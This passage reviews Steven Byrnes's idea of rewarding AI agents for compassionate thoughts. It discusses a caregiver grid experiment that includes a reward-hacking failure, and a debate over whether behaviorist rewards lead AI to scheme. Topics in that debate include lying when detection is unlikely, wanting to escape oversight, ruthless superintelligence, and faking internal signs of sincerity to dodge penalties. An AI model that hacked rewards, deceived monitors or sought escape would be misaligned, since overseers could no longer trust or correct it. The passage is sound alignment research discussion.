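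Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. He thinks the approach deserves more study but accepts that it may be "just not a viable approach at all".

### The caregiver experiment

The closest experiment comes from research on how children acquire values. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) wanted to explain why people keep doing what their parents praised even after the praise stops. They trained an agent in small simulated grids where a caregiver could give it rewards.

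Each grid had five rows and five columns, with a green square and three obstacles in random places. The agent could turn or move forward, and an episode lasted 20 steps. Each move forward carried a penalty of 0.045. The environment gave no reward for reaching the green square, but the caregiver gave 0.4 each time the agent did. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

An ordinary agent trained with PPO learned to reach the square but quickly stopped going there once the caregiver had left. Stopping increased its reward, because moving forward now only lost points.

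The researchers gave another agent an internal social reward model, a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the agent's action. The agent's total reward at each step was

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1 - P) R_i$$

where $R_e$ comes from the environment, $R_s$ from the caregiver and $R_i$ from the internal model. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The results are averages over ten runs.

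The internal reward also helped the agent learn new tasks. In another test, the caregiver trained it in grids with one obstacle, then left it alone for 6,000 episodes in grids with five. It did significantly better than an agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left. It did not do significantly worse than one that still received the caregiver's rewards, though with only ten runs the test could have missed a small difference. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reward model's task is easier because it only has to evaluate a single action, while the policy has to produce a whole sequence of correct actions.

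In a third test, a boulder blocked a second player's way to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached the square, so the agent learned to move the boulder. After the caregiver left, the agent kept helping only if it had the internal reward model.

The method failed when the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. It had found loops that the faulty model scored highly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as reward hacking, with the internal model as the proxy.

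These experiments support one part of Byrnes's proposal by showing that a learned reward can keep a behaviour going if it is trained while a teacher is present and then stays fixed, as the spider detector is supposed to. The setup also avoids the gap in the detector rule, because the model saw the caregiver give rewards of both zero and 0.4.

But the internal model took only the grid and the agent's action as input, and any observer could have recorded both. The agent's reward is therefore still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. The agent couldn't deceive the caregiver, who always knew whether it had reached the square, and the agent's beliefs and desires weren't separate. A test closer to Byrnes's proposal would hide the second player, compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about that player, and let the agent choose not to look.

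The researchers also point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder instead of waiting for the other player to reach the square. The agent would then learn to value moving boulders for its own sake. A reward for caring thoughts could go wrong in the same way if its training examples didn't distinguish concern for a person from something that usually accompanies that concern.

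### How well established the neuroscience is

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a part whose functions are mostly fixed by the genes, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies rewards such as pain, the pleasure of eating when hungry and, he believes, the rewards behind compassion. But in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes his work on social instincts as "armchair hypothesizing" that needs experimental data, especially on how the relevant brain cells connect. In reply to a comment, he called the wider claim that the brain uses reinforcement learning "definitely controversial", partly because researchers define the term so differently.

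Others also think evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by a researcher who proposed something similar in 2016, discusses Byrnes's theory and argues that AI research has neglected training signals compared with network designs and learning rules. But a brain could have many such signals without a detector for thoughts about other people.

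Some evidence supports a step like the one the detector performs. Fiske (2009) reviews brain-imaging studies in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* and concludes that people first categorise someone as human, with a mind, and only then empathise. This fits Byrnes's account of how people avoid compassion by not seeing the other as a person. The review doesn't show that an inborn detector trains a learned one, or that the learned one stops updating when nobody is around.

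Beren Millidge proposed a simpler explanation in 2023. He argues that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, so it didn't have to evolve for its social benefits. Someone else's pain resembles one's own, he says, so the prediction carries over. If he is right, designers might get some empathy without building a special detector. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't so similar and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. He argues that an agent that felt no pain when others were hurt would soon stop expecting any, just as it would stop fearing the hidden spider.

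A psychology experiment complicates that reply. According to USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers work, participants came to care more about a person whose happiness had been linked to rewards for the participants. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped. In Byrnes's theory, a learned desire fades once it no longer predicts reward, so he would have to explain why this one lasted, perhaps by saying that thinking of the person's happiness had become rewarding in itself. The experiment shows that ordinary rewards can influence whom people care about, though it doesn't rule out an inborn circuit.

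An engineer could try Byrnes's mechanism even if the brain works differently. However, Byrnes treats human compassion as proof that a suitable reward function exists, and he would lose that proof if compassion turned out to come from something else.

### Whether a network can keep beliefs and desires apart

Several commenters on Byrnes's February post discussed how to build such a system. One suggested gradient routing, a technique that limits which parameters a training signal can change, so that the rewards based on internals would update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter admitted that such parameters might not exist, and that a network forced to have them might perform worse. Developers would also have to check that training didn't undermine the detector indirectly.

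Another commenter could imagine a system like this for moving objects around, where a program can easily track positions in a model of the world. But the commenter doubted that the brain has one for anything as complicated as caring about other minds. Such a detector needs to find the right concept in a network that learned its own way of representing people, and to keep finding it as the agent learns more.

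A third argued that compassion might be robust because understanding other people is so useful. A similar comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a cybersecurity expert who realises from professional knowledge that someone is about to be hurt. The expert won't unlearn that knowledge to avoid feeling bad, because the expert also earns a good living from it.

This protects the knowledge but not the link to the reward. As Byrnes told the third commenter, an agent can keep a perfectly accurate model of other people in a form that the detector no longer recognises. He doesn't think compassion is especially robust even in humans. On the same day, in a comment on *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, he had called it "generally pretty robust" because it doesn't disappear as people age. The two remarks are compatible if compassion lasts a lifetime but people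 can still avoid it on particular occasions. An AI designer would also need it to hold on every occasion, since a single lapse by a powerful agent could be a disaster.

### Whether behaviorist rewards must lead to scheming

Byrnes writes that behaviorist rewards are "doomed" to produce scheming eventually. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who worked on MONA, replied that Byrnes's arguments show only that this might happen. Shah argued that training rewards an agent for what it does over a limited period, so the agent should learn to seek power only if doing so increases its reward within that period, which is currently short. Another commenter expects companies to train on much longer tasks, perhaps lasting a year or more.

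Byrnes answered that a brain-like agent's plans needn't be limited by the length of its training episodes. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that imagines distant consequences and judges them by what it has learned to want. It shows only that short training episodes don't rule out the agent wanting power, not that the agent will want it.

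Shah also objected that monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit it systematically. In the earlier example with a penalty of 1,000, lying increases expected reward only when the chance of detection is below one in a thousand. If the agent never finds or recognises such a situation during training, it has no opportunity to learn that lying can be worthwhile. Shah suggested starting with a trustworthy human overseer and using each trustworthy AI to help supervise the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to his original text and revised the passage, though he rejects the plan for other reasons.

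He then narrowed his claim to say that the AI would like to escape if it were sure of success, not that it will ever get the chance. A child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, and his parents would have to keep him from ever enjoying heights to prevent that wish. The narrower claim is harder to test, because an agent that would misbehave only when certain of success behaves like a trustworthy one in every test it can recognise.

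Other motives could also explain success in training, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in a post on what it calls the behavioral selection model. An AI might do equally well if it wanted reward itself, had a collection of habits that each suit a particular situation, or had some arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the typical reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode. Such an AI might cheat on a task without planning a takeover years ahead. Byrnes would still expect it to take over if that were the surest way to get the reward, but it would need an opportunity within the episode or would have to care about what happens afterwards.

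In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate people, which usually makes it about as decent as they are, or it can search for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, which makes it ruthless by default. He doesn't think imitation can produce centuries of new science. In his view, a language model that made such progress would have to keep updating itself according to some objective, and would gradually lose the decency it had picked up from human text. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

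One critic in the comments put the chance of getting decent AI at more than 50%, since developers could keep training the model's character throughout, and the model could check new lessons against its existing values, as people often do. The critic also questioned whether imitation and goal-seeking are the only options, since people learn a great deal by noticing things that surprise them. Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, which weakens Byrnes's claim that language models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation and makes the models more like the agents he is worried about.

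The most direct challenge to Byrnes's proposal is that his argument against behaviorist rewards may also apply to rewards for thoughts. A commenter on the 2025 post argued that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, so training would again reward the policy "follow the rules unless you can get away with it". Byrnes partly agreed. He had already written that the post's main weakness was that it didn't explain exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for non-behaviorist rewards.

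Another commenter proposed studying this in small simulated tasks. Researchers could train an agent to use only some of the information available to it, such as a coding agent that sometimes sees the tests it has to pass. They could then penalise activations that initially accompany cheating, vary the form of the penalty, and measure how quickly the agent learns to cheat without triggering the penalty.
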